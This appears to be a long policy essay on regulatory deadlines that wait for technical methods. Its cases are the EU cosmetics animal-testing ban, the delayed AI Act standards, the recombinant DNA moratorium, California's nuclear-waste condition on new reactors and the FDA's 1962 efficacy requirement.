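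Lexgo's *The ban on animal testing under the Cosmetics Regulation* reports concerns that the Commission was enforcing the ban without regard to scientific reality. The objection was reasonable, because if nobody can test a new ingredient properly, consumers might get a worse product or a less safe one. The Commission answered the safety concern well by pointing out that a company cannot sell a product without demonstrating its safety. It accepted that companies would lose some ingredients as a result, but found the size of the loss hard to estimate.

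So the fixed date gave companies a reason to want the method soon. After 2013 they could not use a new ingredient without it, whereas before 2003 they could carry on as they were while it was missing.

This pressure was weaker than the word "ban" suggests, because companies could keep relying on animal data from before the deadlines, so the ban did not threaten their existing ingredients. Most cosmetic ingredients also appear in products such as medicines, detergents or food, and the Commission considered that companies could use animal data gathered to comply with the laws on those products. The ban therefore mainly restricted new ingredients made only for cosmetics. A company content with its current range could wait for someone else to do the research.

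The legislation probably sped up the science, but by much less than was needed for the alternatives to arrive on time. The Commission counted 6 newly validated methods between 1998 and 2002 and 13 between 2003 and 2009, a rise from about 1.2 a year to about 1.9. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway as cell biology improved. Laboratories also take years to validate a method, so part of the work behind the later figure must have started before the 2003 directive.

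The cosmetics industry and the Commission each contributed €25 million to SEURAT-1 (Safety Evaluation Ultimately Replacing Animal Testing), their largest joint research project, which ran from 2011 to 2015. More than 70 research teams worked on predicting the effects of repeated doses, the hardest problem on the list. They aimed to prove the main concepts rather than to deliver a finished replacement for animal tests.

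Taxpayers seem to have paid more than industry for research on alternatives to animal testing. The Commission made about €238 million available for it between 2007 and 2011, or nearly €48 million a year, while industry contributed €5 million a year to SEURAT-1. The comparison is rough, because the public money also served other industries and the figures leave out companies' own research.

The new methods came from both inside and outside the cosmetics industry. The Commission's 2013 list of tests under review includes two artificial tissues for detecting eye irritation, one made by MatTek, an American biotechnology company, and the other by a subsidiary of the cosmetics company L'Oréal. A public laboratory run by the Commission then judged whether such tests worked. Unlike California's carmakers, a cosmetics company could profit directly by selling a new method, and other industries wanted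 the same tests.

The 2013 date held partly because, after 2003, the ban would take effect unless the Commission proposed a new law to postpone it and Parliament and the Council of member states passed that law. Under the 1993 law, the Commission could postpone the ban by itself. The date was also easier to keep because Europe could manage with fewer new ingredients for face cream. Politicians might find it much harder to keep a date that denied patients a new medicine.

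### Why the standards for the AI Act were late

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Other parts of the Act cover general-purpose models. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, or because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment, such as a medical device. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

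Steward, the AI agent that runs a town's waterworks, would probably be high-risk under the EU AI Act, since its failure could endanger people who drink the water. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but Steward's maker would still need to know how to measure both and what level is appropriate.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such details. The Commission asks Europe's recognised standards bodies to write them, and CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards organisations, took on the work for AI. After they publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a system following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, according to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*. A company may comply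 another way, but it then has to show for itself that its system meets those requirements.

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, gives several reasons why this was unrealistic. The timetable was already tight, and the committee responsible was among the largest and most diverse in European standard-setting, which slowed consensus. The Commission also asked for standards in areas "where there is no existing state of the art". A committee can usually write down what good engineers already do, but this one sometimes had to decide what they should do, and running it more efficiently would not have solved that problem.

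By October 2025 the high-risk duties were less than ten months from taking effect. To have the standards ready by the end of 2026, CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed committees to skip the final formal vote if an earlier public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defends this as an exceptional measure that kept the consultation open to everyone. But a committee that skipped the vote would leave any comments from the consultation for the next version, so a standard could be published with a serious flaw that someone had already pointed out.

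The first standard appeared in July 2026. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises, documents and controls its work (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). The high-risk duties were originally due to start about ten weeks earlier.

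Unsurprisingly, the quality management standard came first. Other industries have had such standards for decades, and a committee can write one without knowing how to test whether an AI system is safe. Steward's maker could follow the standard perfectly and still have no estimate of how often Steward would overdose the water.

### From a trigger to fixed dates

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* would have tied their start to the availability of "measures in support of compliance", which might include harmonised standards, technical specifications written by the Commission, or guidelines. The Commission would decide when enough of these existed. The duties would start six months after that decision for high-risk uses and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. If the Commission never made the decision,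 the duties would start on fixed backstop dates, one for each group.

Parliament approved an amended version on 16 June 2026, and the Council did so on 29 June. They dropped the trigger and turned the backstops into ordinary start dates. A spokesperson for Parliament told Out-Law, a legal news service, that lawmakers hoped this would make the rules clearer and more predictable.

| | High-risk uses, such as hiring | AI in regulated products |
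|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | Six months after its decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | Twelve months after its decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Law adopted in 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's version was an allowed-until rule, but a much safer one than California's because late standards could delay companies' duties by at most 16 months. If the Commission had declared the support ready on 1 March 2027, the duties for hiring systems would have started that September. A declaration after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to those systems, because the backstop would have come first.

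The final law therefore gives companies the longest delay that the Commission had proposed, even if every standard is ready early. But it also removes their reason to want the standards late. Under the trigger, a company with experts on the drafting committee could have postponed its duties by a few months by arguing over a definition. Now that the date is fixed, a company that delayed a standard past it would have to meet the duties without the standard's help.

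The milestone in the Commission's proposal was also vague. It did not specify how many standards would be enough, or whether guidelines alone could start the countdown to the rules taking effect. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* complained that businesses would face a "moving target". SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that uncertain timing could complicate a package meant to simplify the law. The fixed dates deal with this complaint fairly well.

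### Was the delay justified?

Companies had a decent argument for more time. Without standards, each one would have to work out for itself what the Act required, pay lawyers and engineers to document its answer, and perhaps redo the work when the standards appeared. Many member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities and assessment bodies that the law relies on. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the rules were postponed partly so that standards and guidance could be in place first. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks, some of which use AI to score loan applicants, welcomed the delay.

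The Commission estimated that its whole package of amendments would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs. That figure does not account for any harm to people from high-risk systems that remain exempt from the rules for longer. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying the changes were technical and did not alter the substance of the requirements.

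This seems hasty. The requirements may be the same on paper, but a person rejected by a faulty hiring system in early 2027 gets no protection from a duty that starts in December. CEN-CENELEC itself wrote that failures and biased decisions by high-risk AI "can deeply ruin lives". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act. A defender of the original date could add that companies had known about the duties since 2024, and that much of what they require, such as record-keeping and letting a person overrule the system, did not depend on a new standard. A better compromise might have been to start those duties on time and delay only the ones that needed a missing method.

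Other critics thought the delay left the real problem in place. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, the requirements will be just as burdensome for companies in 2027.

The delay also gives providers a reason to rush out a first sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes clear that once a provider has lawfully sold one copy of a high-risk system before the start date, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Steward's maker could make a single sale in November 2027 and then sell the unchanged product to hundreds of other towns. Frequent updates limit the advantage for AI companies, but the rule still rewards a provider for not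 making major improvements to an old system, including ones that would make it safer.

None of this is evidence that companies deliberately held up the standards, since a huge committee with a short deadline and an immature science would have been late anyway. But outsiders can tell ordinary slowness from obstruction only if they can see how such a committee works. A complaint about the AI standards led the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, to open an inquiry. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, she asked the Commission to ensure that the process became more transparent.

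Independent suppliers have less room under the AI Act than they had in California. A small company with an excellent way to test hiring software must persuade a committee to adopt it as a harmonised standard, rather than apply to a board for certification, and the committee may include its competitors and potential customers. If the standards bodies fail to produce standards, the Commission can adopt its own common specifications. Companies that follow these are also presumed to comply, so no committee can block a method indefinitely, although the Commission would face the same gaps in the science.

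The new dates are firmer than a trigger would be, but 2 August 2026 was also a fixed date. The law that postponed it took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for high-risk uses would have begun. Companies that had spent heavily to be ready on time gained little over those that had saved their money and waited for a postponement. If important standards are still missing in the autumn of 2027, companies will have some reason to expect another postponement.

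## Two moratoria that waited for a technical proof: recombinant DNA and nuclear power

A prohibited-until rule, unlike an allowed-until rule, gives anyone who wants to proceed a reason to find the missing method. Two American rules of this kind began in the 1970s, with very different results. Biologists paused certain genetic experiments in 1974 until they could do them safely, and by January 1977 specially weakened bacteria were available for the purpose. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until there was a proven way to dispose of the waste, a condition still unmet fifty years later.

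### Why biologists paused

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A researcher typically cuts open a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and inserts a gene from another species. The researcher then puts the ring into a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. The usual bacterium is *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut.

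In June 1971 Robert Pollack, an instructor on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard that Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes cancer in hamster cells. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, recall the fear that the new bacterium might cause cancer in people.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer some experiments voluntarily. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes two types of experiment covered by the request. One gave bacteria drug resistance that their species lacked, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids. The pause would last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread".

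The "or" mattered because it was hard to measure the hazards without making the organisms that the letter asked people not to make. *Trust in Science* quotes the biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who said that benefits and hazards were "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance". The second way out, unlike the first, depended on a question that biologists could answer, because they could measure whether a bacterium survived outside the laboratory before putting anything dangerous in it.

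In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 members of the press and four lawyers. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the suspected risk. Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reports that the geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed turning the standard laboratory *E. coli* into a mutant that would die quickly if it escaped, and volunteered to make it.

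### A limit of one in a hundred million

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major federal funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into rules. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) graded laboratories from P1, an ordinary room with open benches, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks and showers. It also graded bacteria:

- EK1 was the ordinary laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, with suitable plasmids or viruses to carry the foreign DNA.
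- EK2 was a weakened version that had passed laboratory tests of its survival.
- EK3 was an EK2 system whose weakness tests in animals, including humans or other primates, had confirmed.

Each experiment needed a combination of the two. In a "shotgun" experiment, for example, a scientist cuts up an organism's whole DNA and copies the fragments without first knowing what they do. Doing this with DNA from most plants required P2 and EK1, while mouse DNA required P3 and EK2. When NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976, it had not certified any EK2 bacteria, so a scientist who wanted to do a shotgun experiment with mouse DNA had to wait, even if the laboratory was excellent and the experiment harmless. NIH could cut off the funding of anyone who broke the rules, but it had no power over private companies.

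Under the EK2 test, a genetic marker carried with the foreign DNA could not survive outside special laboratory conditions at a frequency above one in 10<sup>8</sup>, or a hundred million, according to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977). *Appendix I* of a later version of the rules specifies that the limit applied whether the weakened bacterium itself survived or passed the DNA to a hardier one before dying.

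Singer thought a laboratory accident might involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If a thousand escaped, the chance that the foreign DNA survived in any of them would be at most about one in 100,000. But a spilled millilitre of dense culture holds perhaps a billion cells and could leave ten survivors, which is one reason the guidelines also required a suitable room.

The limit was demanding but easy to test, because bacteria are numerous. If none of 300 million cells survives, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the survival rate is below one in a hundred million, and 300 million cells fit in less than a millilitre. An AI evaluator would need 300 million independent trials without a failure to be equally confident that a model's failure rate is that low.

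Nobody had derived the figure from a measured danger. According to the guidelines, without experimental data the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon". Biologists had also designed the test conditions to resemble nature, and they might have overlooked some place where the bacteria would thrive. But they knew what they had to achieve, and two laboratories could check each other's results.

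### How Curtiss's group built χ1776

Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama in Birmingham made K-12 depend on substances that a laboratory can supply but that are scarce elsewhere. One was diaminopimelic acid, which the bacterium uses to build its cell wall and without which a growing cell bursts. Another was thymine, a component of DNA.

Combining defects is a good way to make survival very rare. If one cell in 10,000 can survive without the first substance and one in 10,000 without the second, and the two are independent, only one in a hundred million can survive without both. But some early mutants survived a lack of diaminopimelic acid by making a sticky coating that held the cells together, so the group had to remove the genes for the coating too. The finished strain was also sensitive to bile and ultraviolet light. The group named it χ1776, after the year of American independence.

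Federal grants supported the work, according to Curtiss's patent *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, which dates back to a September 1976 application. NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA reviewed the evidence for each proposed EK2 system, and the NIH director made the final decision. By January 1977 the director had certified χ1776 with either of two plasmids, along with one weakened virus. The certification of χ1776 came less than two years after Asilomar and about six months after NIH issued the guidelines.

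At that point nobody had even submitted an EK3 system, but the guidelines offered another route for the main experiments that called for one. A scientist copying DNA from primates could use either EK3 bacteria in a P3 laboratory or EK2 bacteria in a P4 laboratory, so the lack of an EK3 system made such work expensive but did not prevent it.

### Why NIH relaxed the rules

In June 1977 a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reached a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. If ordinary K-12 was safe, scientists had much less need for χ1776, which was also harder to grow. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, an account by the NIH official Talbot, describes the revisions to the guidelines that followed the workshop.

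There were theoretical reasons to agree, because foreign genes usually slow a bacterium's growth. NIH had calculated that if an altered strain began as 90 percent of a population but grew 10 percent more slowly than its natural relatives, it would fall to one in a million in a little over 200 generations. That takes less than nine days at an hour per generation.

NIH lowered most of the required precautions in December 1978. About 80 percent of studies used the *E. coli* strain K-12. NIH eased the rules for K-12 in January 1980 and exempted most of that work in July 1981, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982). In April 1981 the committee discussed a proposal by two scientists to make the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Talbot wrote in 1983 that scientists had made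 millions of recombinant clones and no one had demonstrated an actual hazard.

The standard therefore became less strict after biologists had met it. This was not obviously bad faith, because the 1974 letter had offered better evidence about the hazard as the other way to end the moratorium. But much depended on whether the people assessing that evidence were impartial.

### Scientists judging their own case

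NIH funded the research it regulated. Its advisory committee originally consisted of 14 scientists, including Curtiss, so he belonged to the body that reviewed strains like his. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, defended having scientists from the field on the committee, saying it needed their expertise. The committee gained a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976. In 1978 NIH enlarged it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or public health.

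Grist reports a more serious charge by the historian Susan Wright, who cited the transcript of a meeting where scientists planned an experiment to test the risks. They chose weakened bacteria over known pathogens, although one speaker thought pathogens made more sense scientifically. Another called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist adds that some of the test animals developed tumours anyway.

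A test on weakened bacteria was relevant to the many laboratories that used them, but it was much weaker evidence about recombinant DNA in general. The transcript suggests that the scientists chose the test partly for how the result would look. The consensus at Falmouth also concerned only one strain.

Some evidence comes from people with less at stake. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to the riskier work at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research, essentially under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. Its recommendation supports the original rules but not the later relaxations, which the board never considered.

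Curtiss changed his mind too. According to the National Library of Medicine, he had agreed to the moratorium but came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and called for easier rules. He had built the bacterium that the strict rules required, and easier rules would make it less useful. That makes his view more credible, though easier rules also helped his profession.

The scientists were probably right about K-12. But a committee that wanted to relax the rules for selfish reasons might have reached the same decision, and the good outcome doesn't show that it would have noticed a real danger.

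### California's condition

In 1976, California's legislature amended the 1974 law that had created the state's Energy Commission, according to the Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026), which argues for repealing the amendment. Shortly afterward, voters considered Proposition 15, a much stricter measure that could have closed existing nuclear plants. They rejected it by about two to one, but the amendment stayed in force.

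The amendment exempted the plants at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre. For any other plant, the Energy Commission had to find that there was a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" and that the federal government had approved it, according to LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*. High-level waste is mainly spent reactor fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. The commission would then report its findings to the legislature, which could reject them.

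A companion provision set a similar condition for plants whose spent fuel needed reprocessing to recover usable material. FindLaw's *California Code, Public Resources Code* shows that the commission could keep processing applications for these plants but could not grant a certificate until somebody met the condition. A utility could therefore prepare during the wait if it was willing to pay for work on a plant it might never build.

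The law did not specify what would count as a demonstration. Engineers can show within a few years that a canister is watertight, but nobody can watch a repository for 10,000 years before approving it. The statute requires an approved disposal method, but the facilities to apply it need not be available when the commission makes its finding. This is more lenient than people often assume. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026), for example, describes a ban that lasts until the federal government finds a permanent place for spent fuel.

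The commission reported in January 1978 that no demonstrated and approved technology existed. San Diego Gas & Electric, which wanted to build a plant called Sundesert in the California desert, failed to get an exemption and abandoned the project that year. The commission reviewed the question again in 2005 and reached the same conclusion.

### The Supreme Court allows the ban

Utilities challenged the law because the Atomic Energy Act gives the federal government control over nuclear safety. Environmental Law Reporter describes an earlier case on the same grounds. Pacific Gas and Electric's challenge reached the Supreme Court, which ruled for California in April 1983.

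The court agreed that a state may not regulate the radiological safety of a nuclear plant. But states have long decided whether they need new power stations and what electricity should cost. California argued that its condition was about money. If utilities had nowhere to send spent fuel, their storage pools might fill up and their reactors might have to close, leaving customers to pay. The court accepted this explanation and declined to look for a hidden safety motive, partly because legislators may vote for the same law for different reasons.

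This ruling upheld the condition but made it harder to improve. If California had set its own numerical limit for leaks from a repository, it would have looked much more like a state regulating nuclear safety. The state had to rely on a federal agency to decide what was safe, and could do little to make the agency hurry.

### The waste fee and Yucca Mountain

By then, Congress had set up a national programme. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which became law in January 1983, utilities paid the government a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. For a large reactor of 1,000 megawatts running 90 percent of the time, that comes to almost $8 million a year. In return, the Department of Energy was to begin collecting spent fuel by 31 January 1998.

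The utilities paid for the research but did not control it. In 1987 Congress told the department to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada formally vetoed the site, and Congress overrode the veto in 2002. The department applied for a licence in 2008. Two years later the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application, and Congress then stopped paying for the project.

Yucca Mountain did have a numerical standard, but it changed. The Environmental Protection Agency originally limited the dose to a person living nearby to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. An average American receives about twenty times that dose from natural sources. In 2004 a federal court threw out the 10,000-year cut-off because the National Academy of Sciences had advised the agency to cover the period of greatest risk, which might come much later. The agency kept the 15-millirem limit for the first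 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem a year from then until a million years after the repository closed.

The change was defensible because waste is still harmful after 10,000 years. But it also made the milestone depend even more on a model of water, rock and metal over a period far longer than human history. Nobody could check a million-year forecast by experiment, whereas Curtiss's group could count surviving bacteria.

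Even so, the science did not finally stop the project. In 2015 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished reviewing the application and found that it met most of the requirements. It fell short mainly because the government did not own all the land and water rights it needed. The commission never finished the legal hearings or granted a licence, so Yucca Mountain could not satisfy California's condition.

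The department missed the 1998 deadline, and utilities sued. Taxpayers have paid them more than $10 billion in damages. In 2013 a court ordered the department to stop charging the fee while it had no credible plan for the waste, and collection ended in May 2014. By then the government had built up a fund of tens of billions of dollars, but Congress had to approve any spending from it. Unlike the hazardous-waste deadlines of 1984, this one did not threaten to stop an industry. Reactors kept running, and their spent fuel stayed on site.

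### Finland's repository

Finland has come much closer to disposing of spent fuel. Posiva, a company owned by the country's nuclear utilities, has dug tunnels more than 400 metres deep in the bedrock at Olkiluoto. It plans to seal the fuel in copper canisters and surround them with clay that swells when wet. The municipality of Eurajoki could have vetoed the project but accepted it in 2000. Posiva received a construction licence in 2015, applied for an operating licence in 2021 and began a trial run without spent fuel in 2024.

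Finnish law makes the companies that produce the waste responsible for disposing of it, so the utilities paid for the work and ran it. They also needed the consent of only one municipality, which already had a nuclear plant and the jobs that came with it. It is hard to know how much each of these factors helped. Finland also has far less waste than the United States and different politics.

A working repository at Olkiluoto would be good evidence that the technology exists, but it would not lift California's ban by itself, because California requires approval from an American agency. A federal agency could then review the Finnish design and approve the method before anyone built an American repository. The Energy Commission might still decide that success in Finnish rock showed little about American rock.

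### Why only one milestone arrived

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear power in California |
|---|---|---|
| What someone had to show | Survival of no more than one in 10<sup>8</sup> | A "demonstrated technology", with no figure |
| Who controlled the research | Biologists, many of whom wanted to do the experiments | The federal government |
| Who certified the result | The NIH director, advised by a committee of mostly scientists | A federal agency and the Energy Commission, subject to the legislature |
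| Whether opponents wanted it reached | Those who called the moratorium mostly did | Many did not |

A precise numerical standard helped the biologists, and the later gene-editing summits had none for "broad societal consensus". But precision was probably not decisive, because federal regulators gave Yucca Mountain precise limits and the project still failed. The number for χ1776 was so useful because Curtiss's group could test a strain against it, find out why the strain survived and try again. Researchers get much less help from a number they can only compare with a forecast, as at Yucca Mountain.

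Who controls the research seems more important. The people who wanted to use recombinant DNA could build the weakened bacteria themselves, with techniques they already knew. A California utility that wanted a reactor depended on the government, and could pay its fee for thirty years without getting any closer to one. AI companies would depend on governments in much the same way under the proposed superintelligence treaty.

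The number of approvals also mattered. Disposal needed cooperation from Congress, successive presidents, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and, at least politically, Nevada. If five bodies decide independently and each has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, all five will agree about a third of the time. Curtiss's group essentially needed one agency to agree, and that agency wanted the research to continue. This made success much more likely, but it was also the weakness Wright criticised.

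Berg, Curtiss and many others who accepted the recombinant DNA moratorium were biologists hoping to get back to work. Some outside opponents wanted to go further, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, some of which would have imposed a total moratorium. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

Many supporters of California's condition opposed nuclear power for several reasons, and solving the waste problem would have removed only one of them. Two later ballot proposals show how useful the unmet condition could be to them. Ballotpedia's *California "Nuclear Waste Act" (2012)* describes an attempt to extend it to Diablo Canyon and San Onofre, for which the sponsors submitted no signatures. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The California Nuclear Waste Act* (2013) concluded that a similar proposal would immediately shut down the state's nuclear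 plants. It was widely known that the milestone was many years away, so voting for the condition in practice meant voting to close the plants.

The concern about waste could still have been sincere, since the plants had been producing spent fuel for decades and the government had broken its promise to take it away. But opponents had little reason to help a repository succeed if its success would lead to more reactors.

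Supporters of nuclear power, by contrast, have tried to loosen California's 1976 condition. Nucleation Capital, an investment firm with an interest in the industry, wants the state to declare the condition satisfied because spent fuel is already in safe storage. Storage has a good record, but the statute requires permanent disposal. If the Energy Commission accepted storage instead, it would abandon the condition while claiming that someone had met it.

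### Ending the ban without the proof

California's politicians are now considering another way to end the moratorium. Penn reports that they worry less than before about spent fuel and more about reaching the state's target of entirely clean electricity by 2045. In August 2026 the legislature passed AB 2647, which commissions an assessment of new nuclear plants, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September. Its sponsor, Lisa Calderon, argued that California had made a choice fifty years earlier "based on the technologies and needs of that era", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026). She gave climate change and affordable electricity as reasons to reconsider, neither of which bears on whether engineers can dispose of waste.

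The assessment does not lift the ban, and support for nuclear power in the state has limits. Baustin (2026) reports in *Gavin Newsom says he won’t extend operations for California’s sole nuclear power* that the governor had decided not to extend the life of Diablo Canyon, the last plant in operation. Rochelle Becker of the Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility, which opposes new plants, says the state can meet its environmental goals without them.

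Lifting the ban might also change very little. In Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026), Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an earlier agreement to close Diablo Canyon, says that no Californian utility or independent producer has had "the slightest interest" in building more nuclear plants, because of their cost. He is a long-standing environmental campaigner, but the record elsewhere supports him. Most American states had no such ban, yet utilities built very few reactors after the 1980s. California's rule helped to stop Sundesert in 1978, but in later decades it may mostly have banned plants that nobody wanted to build. That would also explain why utilities did not push harder to end it.

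Other states with similar conditions have removed or weakened them, although no permanent repository had opened. Wisconsin repealed its restrictions in 2016 and West Virginia did so in 2022. Illinois had used almost the same words as California, requiring a "demonstrable technology or means" of disposal. It allowed small reactors under a 2023 law and large ones under one its governor signed in January 2026. In 2017, Kentucky replaced its requirement that a new plant have a means of permanent waste disposal with one that utilities already knew how to meet, a plan for storing the waste safely.

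## Medicines: proof of efficacy after 1962, and the generic version of Premarin

After Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris amendments in October 1962, a company had to prove that a new drug worked, using "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Drug companies could run these investigations themselves, whereas California's utilities could not do the research that would have lifted the ban on new reactors. Drug approval is now a common model for proposals to regulate AI, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judged the evidence, did not define an adequate and well-controlled investigation in detail until 1970, eight years after the law began to require them.

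Since 1938 companies had needed to show only that a drug was safe. The law changed in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The problem with thalidomide was its safety, and the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept it off the American market under the old law. But Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry for years, mainly over prices, and alarm about thalidomide gave his bill the support it needed.

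Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. Under the 1962 amendments, each drug needed the agency's approval. The agency nominally had 180 days to decide, but could take longer if the review required it.

### How a controlled trial shows that a drug works

Suppose 100 people with hay fever take a new pill and 75 feel better within a week. This is weak evidence that the pill works, because many of them would have improved without it. Hay fever comes and goes, and people tend to seek treatment when it is at its worst.

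A controlled trial measures how many patients would have improved without the pill. Researchers take 200 patients with hay fever and randomly assign half to the pill and half to an identical-looking dummy. The two groups then differ only by chance in age, severity and everything else, including causes of hay fever that nobody has thought of. If neither the patients nor their doctors know who has the real pill, their hopes cannot bias the comparison.

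Suppose that 75 patients improve on the pill and 60 on the dummy. If the pill did nothing, chance would produce a gap that large in its favour less than 2 percent of the time. Researchers can therefore conclude that the pill probably caused the difference, even if they don't know how it works. They learn much less about rare harms, because a trial with 100 people on the pill would almost certainly miss a side effect that affects one in 10,000.

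This method already existed in 1962. British researchers had published a randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis in 1948. The United States had no official account of which trials were good enough, and too few people who knew how to run them. Both problems are much easier to solve than the lack of a method.

### The review of drugs already on sale

The amendments also required the FDA to evaluate the efficacy of drugs it had approved on safety alone between 1938 and 1962, a programme described in FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. RAPS's *FDA Looks to Surge Approach to Complete DESI Review* says these drugs could stay on the market until the agency reviewed them, as long as their makers did not substantially change them. The law thus prohibited new drugs until they were proven effective but allowed old ones until they were reviewed, which gave the makers of doubtful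 old drugs a reason to stall.

In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the older drugs. The academy's panels of medical experts rated each claim as "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective" or "ineffective". They often had few good trials and relied partly on their own clinical judgement. If they rated a claim "probably effective" or "possibly effective", the company had a limited time to find better evidence or remove the claim from the label.

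By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051, nearly a third, not effective, with 167 still undecided. Doctors had been prescribing many of the ineffective products for years, which is strong evidence that ordinary medical experience had not been weeding out useless drugs.

But the review was slow. The American Public Health Association and a group representing older people sued over the delay, and in 1972 a federal court ordered the FDA to finish within about four years. The FDA missed that deadline. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) describes an FDA list from August 2006 that still had 17 items, nearly 44 years after the law passed. According to RAPS, the programme never looked at some products.

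### The 1970 definition and the court cases

A dispute over one of the older drugs forced the FDA to define its standard. Upjohn sold Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics. The academy's reviewers found no good evidence that the combination worked better than its parts, and the FDA moved to take it off the market. Upjohn demanded a hearing first. If every company could have insisted on a full hearing for every drug, the review might have lasted even longer.

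In September 1969 the FDA issued rules requiring a company to produce evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies before it could have a hearing. The rules listed what such a study needed. A federal court in Delaware struck them down because the FDA had not let the public comment, so the agency followed the proper procedure and reissued them in May 1970.

Under the FDA's 1970 regulation, a study needed a clear objective, a suitable way of choosing patients and assigning them to groups, steps to reduce bias, and a proper statistical analysis. It also had to compare the drug with a placebo, another active drug, no treatment, or the known course of the disease in earlier patients. The last option is weaker than a randomised comparison, but it is reasonable for a disease that almost always kills, and allowing it left room for cases where the usual trial would be impossible or cruel.

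Upjohn argued that Panalba's wide use by doctors was substantial evidence. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *Upjohn v. Finch* (1970). The industry's trade association then challenged the new regulation and lost in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association v. Richardson* the same year. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court agreed that the FDA could refuse a hearing to a company with no evidence that met the standard, and that doctors' belief in a drug was not enough.

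Companies could fairly complain that the agency had supplied the details long after their products went on sale. But the law had included the words "well-controlled" since 1962, and the regulation defining them mostly hurt companies that had not run a careful trial.

### Who paid for the trials, and what they cost

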